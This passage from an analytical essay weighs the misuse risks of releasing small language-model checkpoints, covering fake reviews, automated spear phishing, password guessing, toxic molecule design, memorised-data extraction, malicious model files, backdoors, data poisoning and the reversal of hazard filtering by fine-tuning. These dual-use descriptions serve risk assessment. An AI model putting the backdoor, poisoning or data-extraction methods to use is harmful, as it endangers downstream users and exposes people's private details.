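Here N is the number of characters in the review, and x₁ to x_N are the characters. P_F is the probability that the network trained on fake reviews assigns to the next character, and P_R is the same probability from the network trained on real reviews. The method works because a network of limited size can't reproduce all the patterns in its training text, and their absence can be detected.

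Trained on 120,000 real and 120,000 fake reviews, the detector had an F-score of 0.98. (The F-score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged reviews that are fake, with a maximum of 1.) With only 1,000 of each, it scored 0.80. Using a larger network helped the attacker very little at this task. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 units lowered the detector's score by only 2.7%, while training took more than five times as long. By the same calculation as before, that change increases the network from about 13 million to about 51 million parameters.

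The detector needs examples from the attacker's own model, which a website may not have. Adelani and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors on their GPT-2 reviews, and even the best combination had an error rate of 22.5%, which is too high for a website to delete reviews automatically.

### Posts that people click on

Phishing means tricking people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016), two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, presented a tool that did this automatically on Twitter. The tool selected promising users, wrote each one a short post on a topic they often discussed, and sent it at an hour when they were usually online. In the tests, the links led harmlessly to Google. Seymour and Tully say they wanted to raise awareness and help companies test their own staff.

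Seymour and Tully's 2016 slides, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, describe a network with three layers of about 500 units each, or roughly 5 million parameters plus those for its vocabulary. Of 90 people who received a post, between 30% and 66% clicked on the link. The lower figure counts only the 27 clicks that clearly came through Twitter, while the higher one includes clicks that may have come from automated programs that check links. Seymour and Tully compare this with 5% to 14% for ordinary mass phishing and 45% for messages tailored by hand.

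They also held a two-hour contest between the tool and a person who pasted prepared messages:

| | Person | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 129 | 819 |
| Clicks, at most | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks per target | 38% | 34% |

These figures come from Seymour and Tully (2018), *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*. The slides give the person's total as about 200 targets, which would lower the person's rate to about 25% and make the tool look more persuasive. By the paper's later count, the tool was no more persuasive than the person but was over six times faster.

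The language model may have contributed only part of this success. The contest left out the timing of the posts, and the tool's highest possible click rate was about half of what it had been in the first test. In another research project, only 2 of 41 scammers replied to emails written by a simple statistical text generator. Seymour and Tully attribute the difference partly to Twitter, where people expected short posts and tolerated bad grammar. They did not compare the network's posts with a fixed sentence that mentioned the same topic, so it is unknown how many clicks were due to the network's writing.

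Researchers who study tailored phishing now use far more capable models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used posts from 200 Instagram users and found that ten posts per person were enough for commercial and open models to write highly personal emails. A 5-million-parameter model would struggle to write a whole email in good English, let alone answer a reply.

### Guessing passwords

The smallest successful model in this group guesses passwords. Websites usually store passwords in scrambled form. A thief who steals the password file can test guesses against it without being locked out, so it helps to have a program that tries likely passwords first.

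Melicher, Ur and colleagues (2016), in *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, trained networks to predict each character of a password from the ones before it. To get the probability of a whole password, they multiplied the steps together:

$$P(\text{bad}) = P(b)\cdot P(a\mid b)\cdot P(d\mid ba)\cdot P(\text{end}\mid bad)$$

The large network had 15,700,675 parameters and the small one 682,851. In a test on passwords of at least eight characters that contained capitals, lower-case letters, digits and symbols, the large network guessed 70% within 10¹⁵ attempts, compared with 57% for the next best method. The small network was almost as good on eight-character passwords but fell further behind on those of 16 or more characters, which are more like English phrases. It did better than the large network on one of the four sets of passwords.

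Melicher and colleagues built these networks to measure how strong a password is. The small one compresses to about 640 kilobytes, so it can run inside a web page and warn people as they type, without the password having to leave the computer. On one set of 3,062 passwords, it overrated the strength of 164, while the best existing meter of this kind overrated 270. *Better Passwords through Science (and Neural Networks)* (;login:, 2017) describes how the group later turned it into a meter that also advises people on how to improve a password. According to Dark Reading's *Neural Networks Help Users Pick More-Secure Passwords* (2020), a small network can also replace long lists of forbidden passwords. Researchers still use the original design for comparison, for example in *KAPG* (2025).

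Attackers and defenders both need models that guess passwords well, because a password-strength meter can only warn users about weak passwords if it is good at guessing them. A rule against releasing such models would therefore also remove a good defence.

### Molecules and proteins

The best-known warning about a specialised model comes from drug design. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company whose software proposes new molecules and normally avoids those likely to be toxic. For a conference on the risks of new technology, the researchers set it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents.

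Nobody made any of these molecules. The toxicity scores were predictions, and making a dangerous substance takes materials, equipment and skills that the software does not provide. Urbina and colleagues did not report a parameter count, but the recurrent networks common in this kind of work often have between a few million and a few tens of millions of parameters, so the generator may well have been no larger than a small checkpoint. However, it was trained on molecules rather than English, it depended on a second model trained on toxicity data, and the researchers themselves chose the harmful goal.

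Protein language models are an even clearer example of small models being useful in science. They learn from the amino acid sequences of natural proteins, much as a text model learns from sentences. Researchers at Meta released the ESM-2 family in 2022, with models ranging from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, the second-smallest having 35 million. Biologists use such models to turn a protein into a list of numbers, from which another small model can predict a property of the protein.

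Sequence models can be useful at sizes where text models are not, partly because their vocabularies are small. ESM-2 has 33 tokens, most of which stand for single amino acids, and its smallest model stores 320 numbers for each token, or about 10,600 parameters in all. That is 0.1% of the model's total, whereas one of the small models in the scaling study uses 99% of its parameters for its vocabulary. Password models have the same advantage, since a keyboard has only about a hundred characters.

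A protein model also has to learn only which amino acids tend to occur together, rather than store many unrelated facts. Its users are specialists who have their own questions and know how to interpret its output.

Perhaps the most important difference is that mistakes often matter little. A thief's computer can discard a billion wrong passwords automatically, and a drug company can score thousands of molecules and look only at the best. Weiss similarly discarded half of his comments by hand. A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its user can easily recognise the good results. This doesn't work for someone who asks a text model for dangerous instructions, because a person who could spot the mistakes would hardly need the instructions.

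Size still matters for protein models. The two smallest ESM-2 models are clearly worse than the larger ones at predicting a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. The gains can disappear among the largest models, however. On ProteinGym, a large collection of laboratory measurements of mutations, the 650-million-parameter version does about as well as the 15-billion-parameter one.

Recent risk assessments of biological models focus more on what a tool does than on its parameter count. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 biological AI tools by how much their abilities could help someone misuse them and how easy they were to obtain and use. They placed 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. The US National Academies concluded that year that AI tools could help to design toxins but not a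 new virus, and that a lack of suitable data was a major limit. A few months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford designed working viruses that infect bacteria, using models with about 7 billion parameters that they had trained further on one family of such viruses. The most difficult work has therefore come from models about a hundred times larger than a small checkpoint, and even those needed specialised data.

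### How much a general text checkpoint would have helped

The models differ in how much general language they had learned before their specialised training. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) describes a recent case in which researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on passwords.

| Model | Parameters | Specialised data | Started from a general text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melicher and colleagues | 0.7 and 15.7 million | At least 33 million passwords | No |
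| Seymour and Tully | About 5 million, plus vocabulary | Over 2 million tweets | No, but used ready-made word data |
| Smallest ESM-2 | 8 million | Protein sequences | No |
| Yao and colleagues | About 13 million | 617,000 reviews | No |
| Weiss | 124 million | 18,896 comments | Yes |
| Adelani and colleagues | 124 million | Up to 3.6 million reviews | Yes |
| Anand and colleagues | 124 million | 9.5 million passwords | Yes |

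(Two of these studies give the size of the smallest GPT-2 as 117 million, the figure OpenAI first published.)

One answer is that a general checkpoint would have helped very little. All the models in the table with fewer than 100 million parameters were trained without one, because their developers had enough specialised data, much of it public. For molecules and proteins, a model of English would be practically useless. Even for passwords, which often contain English words, Melicher and colleagues were surprised to find that adding dictionaries to the training data made their network worse at guessing long passwords. They suspect that the network could not distinguish the words from the passwords.

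A general checkpoint helps when specialised text is scarce. The comments Weiss collected would have totalled fewer than 4 million words even if they had averaged 200 words each, compared with 57 million in the reviews that Yao and colleagues used. It is hard for a model to learn fluent English from so little text. GPT-2 had already learned it from 40 gigabytes of web pages, so it only had to learn the subject and style from the comments. Using GPT-2 also saved Weiss, a self-described novice programmer, from having to design a network.

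Adelani and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their volunteers rated the fluency of reviews from 1 to 5:

| Source of the reviews | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 2.95 | 3.49 |
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 3.06 | 2.70 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Older type of network, built for reviews | 3.21 | 3.04 |

On Amazon, the fine-tuned GPT-2 and the purpose-built network scored almost the same. On Yelp, GPT-2 was ahead by about a quarter of a point, but only after fine-tuning, which raised its score by 0.6. GPT-2 also stayed on topic better in at least one example, where the purpose-built network was given a complaint about a shirt and generated one about a restaurant. That network had roughly 86 million parameters by a rough calculation, so it was also in the size range of a small checkpoint. General training seems to have improved quality modestly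 and convenience more. Adelani and colleagues emphasise the convenience because it lets people with little skill carry out the attack.

The password results point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. With 100 million guesses, the GPT-2 model that Anand and colleagues fine-tuned found 22.53% of the test passwords, while an earlier model trained only on passwords had found 19.37%. Anand and colleagues attribute the gain to GPT-2's knowledge of language. But their model was also larger (12 layers against 8) and trained on the data three times instead of once. They acknowledge that they did not test these changes separately, so the language knowledge may explain all of the gain or hardly any. With 100,000 guesses, an ordinary rule-based tool did slightly better than either model.

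All the evidence for the second answer comes from GPT-2, which is larger than a small checkpoint and was trained on about twenty times as much text as the biggest models in the scaling study. Starting from one of the scaling-study models would probably help a misuser less, and starting from a well-trained model such as Monad would probably help more. The scaling-study models' 256-token limit would not prevent fake reviews or comments, because a 100-word comment fits easily within it.

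The answer is different for a checkpoint that its developers have already specialised. If someone releases a 10-million-parameter model trained on leaked passwords or toxicity data, they have already done the hazardous part of the work, so the model's small size is no reassurance. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that "any improvement in password modeling carries some offensive risk" without using size as an excuse, and they promise to release their code under a licence meant for defensive research. Their acknowledgement describes the risk more accurately than a parameter count would, though the licence is unlikely to deter a criminal.

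A developer could directly measure how much a released general checkpoint contributes to the harm by fine-tuning it on a few thousand reviews, training an identical network from scratch on the same reviews, and asking readers to compare the results. None of these studies did this with a general model below 100 million parameters, though both training runs would be short at this size.

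## What one more small release adds for a would-be misuser

A small checkpoint can be useful to a spammer and still add almost no risk if the spammer already has something better. Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea of marginal risk into six steps, adapted from how computer security experts analyse threats. They checked seven earlier studies of AI misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. They think this explains much of the disagreement about open models, since people were analysing different parts of the problem.

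### Six steps applied to spam

Spam is probably the most plausible misuse of a general text model with 50 million parameters. The six steps would go roughly as follows:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is one person with a laptop, who fine-tunes the model on old spam and generates thousands of short messages. A government agency would use a larger model.
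2. Establish how much harm already occurs without open models. Spammers have long sent messages in bulk from templates, and simple phrase-swapping programs can produce thousands of versions of a text.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Many filters also check the links and the sender, which better wording does nothing to disguise.
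4. Look for evidence that the model adds something. It offers more variety than a template, so it might get past filters that look for repeated wording. Larger free models offer the same variety in better English.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. With open weights, they can generate as many examples as they like and train a detector on them, as Yao and colleagues did for fake reviews.
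6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The main assumptions here are that better models stay free and that filters keep working. The closest evidence on models this small comes from fake reviews and Twitter posts, not from email spam.

On this analysis, the marginal risk is very low, mostly because of the fourth step. A small model needs far less computing power, but a laptop running a 7-billion-parameter model could already handle the largest disinformation campaign that Puri simulated, so the reduction would help a misuser little. It might matter to someone who wanted to generate spam on hijacked phones or other weak devices, but that person could already use Pythia-70M or Monad.

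A small base model also never learned to refuse requests, but neither did the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

Applying these steps does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, where defenders can use the same tools. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators let people without technical skill make pictures of a specific person and had already caused documented harm. Many of those generators run on a phone or a laptop, so a model that needs little computing power can still pose considerable marginal risk.

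Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it warns that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm may follow, partly because others can fine-tune the model. This warning matters less for a small checkpoint, since a misuser can fine-tune the better alternatives too.

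### What a replacement would cost

Suppose that nobody had published a suitable model and the spammer had to train one. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs a billion tokens of text. Training it takes

$$C = 6 \times (5\times10^{7}) \times 10^{9} = 3\times10^{17}\ \text{operations}$$

An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training a large model efficiently, about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that speed the run would take 750 seconds, or about 12 minutes.

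Renting the chip costs very little. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price Guide 2026* lists the company's own price as $3.49 an hour since October 2026, billed by the second, so the run would cost 73 cents. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a market range of about $2 to $12 an hour, or roughly 40 cents to $2.50 for the run. Both companies rent out chips themselves. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that chips for immediate rental had sold out. Even at ten times Jarvislabs' price, the run would cost about $7.30.

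Twelve minutes is too optimistic, because a tiny model's calculations are too small to keep the whole chip busy and much of the time goes on moving data. Kricheli and colleagues needed about two hours per model on average, although at the speed assumed here even their largest run would have taken under half an hour. Their chips may have been slower than an H100. At a tenth of the assumed speed, training would take about two hours and cost about $7.

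The estimate leaves out failed attempts, preparing the text and learning how to train a model. Public code and ready-made collections of text reduce that work, but a beginner might still need a few days. The estimate also assumes a short training run. Repeating Monad's training on 180 billion tokens would take about 42 hours at the ideal speed and cost about $150, or ten times as much at the slower speed. Preparing text of that quality could cost far more than renting the chip.

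Hardly any spammer would bother with a model this small, because anyone can download better ones. In late 2026, downloadable models ranged from small ones such as Qwen3.5-0.8B to those with a trillion parameters or more. Even the older Qwen3-0.6B wrote clearly better than the 28.9-million-parameter model in Cheng and colleagues' test.

### How much far stronger models helped in a laboratory

Spam takes little skill. For dangerous biology, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. Neither study involved laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle.

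*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks like those involved in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers switched off.

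Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. People in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial cannot rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% without it) and got further through almost every step the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

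The benefit was much clearer on computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

Hong and colleagues' result is more useful as an upper reference point for a small checkpoint than as a worst case for the most advanced AI. If models thousands of times larger than the checkpoint gave beginners only modest help with lab work, a model that scores near chance on school science questions should give them practically none. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't change this, because the benefit they measured came from models that were good at the tasks. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as a worst case for the most advanced AI, and today's models are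 considerably stronger than those of mid-2025.

### Text memorised from private data

Comparing a small model with better ones is little help in judging its risk when the harm comes from what that particular model contains. The clearest case is text memorised during training. If a hospital trains a small model on patient records and publishes it, somebody may be able to extract details that no other model contains. A misuser couldn't get those details by renting a chip for 12 minutes and training a similar model.

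Public text may later disappear from the web, but a model trained on it can still reproduce it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes recovering passages from GPT-2 that were no longer on the web pages they came from.

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models memorise more when they are larger, the passage occurs more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. In a sample chosen to favour repeated passages, the share of passages memorised rose by 19 percentage points with a tenfold increase in model size. Models rarely memorised text that occurred only once.

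An experiment in *Extracting Training Data* shows how model size and repetition together affect memorization. One document in GPT-2's training data repeated some web addresses more often than others. Given the start of an address, the largest GPT-2 could produce every one that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest produced none. With an extra hint, the smallest produced one, which occurred 359 times.

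Two studies tested whether Pythia models reproduce personal details. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) used 483 hand-checked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) used 500 documents with an email address or phone number and ran the model 32 times for each. Maricato counted a detail as leaked only if the model didn't also produce it after an unrelated prompt, which excludes details the model might write in any context.

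*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) covers models fine-tuned on sensitive text. The attacker needed no private text to start and had the model generate about 4 million tokens. The table gives the share of passages or details extracted in each test.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages, Carlini and colleagues | 4% (125 million parameters) | 7% (6 billion) |
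| 483 personal details, Subramani and colleagues | 2.7% (160 million) | 13.6% (6.9 billion) |
| 500 documents, Maricato | 5.6% (410 million) | 16.6% (6.9 billion) |
| Fine-tuned on court cases, *Analyzing Leakage* | 9.4% (124 million) | 23.0% (774 million) |
| Fine-tuned on company emails, *Analyzing Leakage* | 6.3% (124 million) | 7.2% (774 million) |
| Fine-tuned on health-care reviews, *Analyzing Leakage* | 11.3% (124 million) | 13.6% (774 million) |

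Smaller models leak less in every row, but in some rows only slightly less. After fine-tuning on emails or reviews, a model with a sixth of the parameters leaked almost as much as the larger one. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* (2024) reports a similarly small gap for models fine-tuned on repeated passages, with 40% memorised at 125 million parameters and 43% at 350 million. The 4% in the first row probably overstates memorisation, because a GPT-2 model that had not trained on that collection still completed 2% of the passages.

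The smaller models in the table all have more parameters than a small checkpoint. The best evidence on checkpoints of that size comes from Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue it exactly for 32 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia had memorised 95.6% of the passages that Pythia-70M had memorised. By their figures, the small model had memorised about a fifth as many passages as the large one, although it has about 170 times fewer parameters.

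Pythia-70M leaks some of its training data, but it exposes almost nothing that the larger public model doesn't. Anyone who wants that text could also look for a copy of the training data itself.

This reassurance doesn't hold for models trained on private data, even much smaller ones. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), researchers trained separate networks on the emails of individual employees at Enron, an American energy company. By the same rough calculation as for the fake-review generator, each network had about 13 million parameters. The researchers looked for ten credit card and social security numbers that appeared in the emails, and extracted three. A network with only 600,000 parameters memorised a random nine-digit number that the researchers had inserted once into its training text. Training these networks involved many passes through a few megabytes of text, so even a number that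 appeared once in the text came up repeatedly.

Some small models trained on sensitive text have leaked very little. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues tried to link the invented names they had given 27,906 patients to the patients' medical conditions. Their simple attacks worked better than chance but worse than guessing the most common conditions. This is weak evidence that a small text generator trained on clinical notes would be safe to publish, because BERT fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Carlini and colleagues found that another family of gap-filling models memorised about a tenth as much as ordinary language models of similar size. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a 170-million-parameter model leaked almost no email addresses and no phone numbers, but it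 was a diffusion model, which is also an unusual type.

Developers can reduce memorisation of long passages by removing duplicate text from the training data. Among passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, Carlini and colleagues found that models memorised 1.2% with deduplication and 3.6% without it. Maricato found no measurable benefit for personal details, perhaps because an email address can recur in many documents that are otherwise different. Moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training doesn't help, since Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position had no effect on whether the Pythia models memorised it.

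Differential privacy is more effective. It limits how much any single record can influence training and adds random noise to hide what remains. In *Analyzing Leakage*, differential privacy cut the share of details extracted from the 124-million-parameter model to between 2% and 5%. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The risk looks low for the scaling-study checkpoints because their training texts are public, the models saw each text three times, and they had far more text than they could store. Their very large vocabulary counts slightly against them, since the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models of about 18 million parameters memorise more when they have larger vocabularies. Kricheli and colleagues could check by searching the training texts for email addresses, giving the largest model the words before each one, and counting how many it completes.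 This would probably take an afternoon and would address a risk that their argument from size doesn't cover.

### Unsafe and corrupted files

A model file can be dangerous even if the model can't write a sentence, because some common file formats can contain code as well as numbers, and that code runs when the file is opened. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes how attackers can use this to hide malicious code in files on model-sharing sites, sometimes after taking over a trusted account. The model's size doesn't matter, since a file with 5 million parameters can carry the same code as one with 5 billion.

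An honest developer can avoid most of this risk by using a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors. This takes almost no effort and means users don't have to trust the developer's account.

Attackers can also corrupt the model itself. *Patronus* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model does well on ordinary tests, so other people download it, fine-tune it and build it into their products. The attacker wants the backdoor to survive the fine-tuning.

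It is less clear whether small models are easier to corrupt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about the same number of malicious documents was enough to corrupt models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on about 20 times as much clean text. None of those models was as small as these checkpoints. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), however, reports that sensitivity to malicious data varies with both model size and the stage of training.

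How people use a model probably matters more than its size. A small model that sorts messages or writes the first words of a reply can affect a much larger system, and developers may check a minor component less carefully than the main model. The checkpoints from a scaling study are unlikely to end up in a product, so corrupting one would achieve little. Withholding them would not stop an attacker, who could train and publish a model anyway. Developers can publish a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file that lets users confirm their copy is unaltered.

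### Whether negligible risks add up

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every release looks harmless if developers compare each new model with those already available. Yet together these releases create the supply that the next developer points to. Kricheli and colleagues alone added about 1,900 files, none of which would make a noticeable difference on its own.

For most misuse of general text models, there is a good reply. A spammer needs one model that works, and a thousand worse ones are no extra help. If a is a measure of how well a model does the job, a release adds only

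$$\max(0,\ a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{best}})$$

where a_best belongs to the best free model the spammer can run. For a small checkpoint this is almost always zero, and adding up 1,900 zeros still gives zero.

The reply fails for harms that are specific to each file. Two models trained on different private records expose different people, and every file that can run code gives an attacker another opportunity. These risks add up, so even a small one is worth checking for if the check takes little effort. A large variety of models might also make machine-written text harder to detect, because a detector works best when it has examples from the model that wrote the text. One more small checkpoint would add little to that difficulty, since anyone can already create a new variant by fine-tuning an old one.

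Gradual improvement is harder to dismiss, because each release may add little while the total gain is large. After ten releases, each slightly better than the last, the best free model may be far more capable. Comparing a new model with those available several years ago, as well as last month, would show this gain. The scaling-study checkpoints would add little even compared with what was available in 2019, when OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with more parameters and far more training. A small model with much better training, such as Monad, might be more capable than anything freely available then.

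## Whether filtered training data and withheld serving code protect anyone

Kricheli and colleagues defend the release by saying that their checkpoints are small, the training texts are prefiltered, and the code is not for serving models. The last two facts offer little protection. The filters mostly removed poorly written text, not dangerous text, and anyone with a laptop and a free software library can run the checkpoints.

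### What the filters removed

The scaling study used five public collections of text, whose developers cleaned them in different ways:

| Collection | Contents | What the developers filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | English web pages, from Google | Fragments, placeholder text, computer code, repeated passages, and any page with a word from a list of obscenities |
| RedPajama-V2 | Web pages in five languages, from the company Together | Rather little; pages come with quality scores so that users can build their own filters |
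| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | Formatting, reference lists and similar sections |
| Cosmopedia | Textbooks, stories and articles that the language model Mixtral wrote for Hugging Face | Near-duplicates and text that overlaps with common tests |
| peS2o | Academic papers, from the Allen Institute for AI | Papers that are very short, garbled or not in English |

None of these filters targets weapons, poisons or malicious software. C4's list of obscenities comes closest to a rule about content, but it would delete a harmless page on sexual health and keep a well-written one on nerve agents. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list was especially likely to remove pages about gay and lesbian people, though many of those pages were inoffensive.

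Cosmopedia is probably the least hazardous of the five, because a chat model wrote it from prompts on mostly educational topics. peS2o is more concerning because it contains many papers on medicine and biology, and papers of this kind were used as the examples of what to remove for the best-known hazard filter.

Quality filtering may make a small model slightly more useful to someone misusing it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models with little training compute do worse when trained on unfiltered web text, while large models with enough training do best without any filter. The scaling-study models had little training compute, so filtering probably improved their writing.

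### A filter for dangerous biology

The most thorough public test of hazard filtering, which removes text on dangerous subjects, comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They filtered a large collection of web text in two stages:

1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, which gave them 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks.
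2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and returns the harmless ones. This was a smaller language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test, but only about half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary science. A second-stage classifier reduces such mistakes, but the researchers left it out of their strong filter and removed everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much compute as training a model.

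O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, about 90 times the size of the largest scaling-study checkpoint, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone and also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately.

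| Test | Without hazard filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, answers shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |

The strong filter reduced the model's score to chance on the harder version, with little loss of general knowledge. The first column shows that a model can still learn hazardous biology from "prefiltered" data. The model without a hazard filter learned a good deal of it from DCLM, a collection whose developers had already selected pages strictly for quality.

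### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering training data would do little to protect open weights if anyone could quickly teach the model the material that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, about 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred.

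This attack was inexpensive, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the test and its accompanying papers cost over $200,000 to put together. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are less confident in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They write that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle obtaining the text would be.

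Such an attack would be a much larger share of a small checkpoint's training. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of what the 6.9-billion-parameter models had originally trained on, but they would be about a fifth of the original training for the largest scaling-study models, counting all three passes. By the usual formula, the attack on a 76.5-million-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly an hour on one rented chip even at a tenth of its efficient speed. Someone who already had the text could just as well train a new model on it, so filtering the original model's data would barely delay them.

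Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by retraining the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The added risk is limited because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can look up the text could also read it without the model. The 256-token limit of the scaling-study checkpoints reduces the risk further.

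### Facts are easier to remove than habits

Hazard filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and has been less successful with general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two projects in which researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to be safe. The resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. A possible reason is that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise it, whereas it can learn a fact about a virus only from specific sources.

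Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across the field. Filtering a whole area of science or engineering out of the training data seems to have a lasting effect, but filtering out toxicity or a very narrow scientific topic does not. Details of the method also matter, since a filter that researchers tried on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, was ineffective.

Filtering hazardous documents out of the training data is a weak safeguard for small models. Their more plausible misuses are spam and fake reviews. A model can learn to write these from ordinary emails and restaurant reviews, so there is no particular set of dangerous documents to remove. A biology filter would remove facts that the model could barely store or use, but leave the writing ability that a spammer wants.

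### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They did not have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

Medical text is scattered across the web. Only about 23% of the documents examined contained no medical tokens at all. In the documents that the document filter flagged, about half the tokens were not medical, so deleting those documents also removed a lot of harmless text. But models can learn from short passages left in place. GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

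To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford first analysed a 9-billion-parameter model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 features related to medicine and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated one. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run, and ran it over the training text.

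Training can use the labels in two ways. In the milder one, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training ignores how well it predicts them. In the stricter one, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. For example, in a sentence about a nurse inserting a catheter, the model would see the word "nurse" followed by placeholders.

The researchers measured the effect by asking how much compute an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does:

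$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

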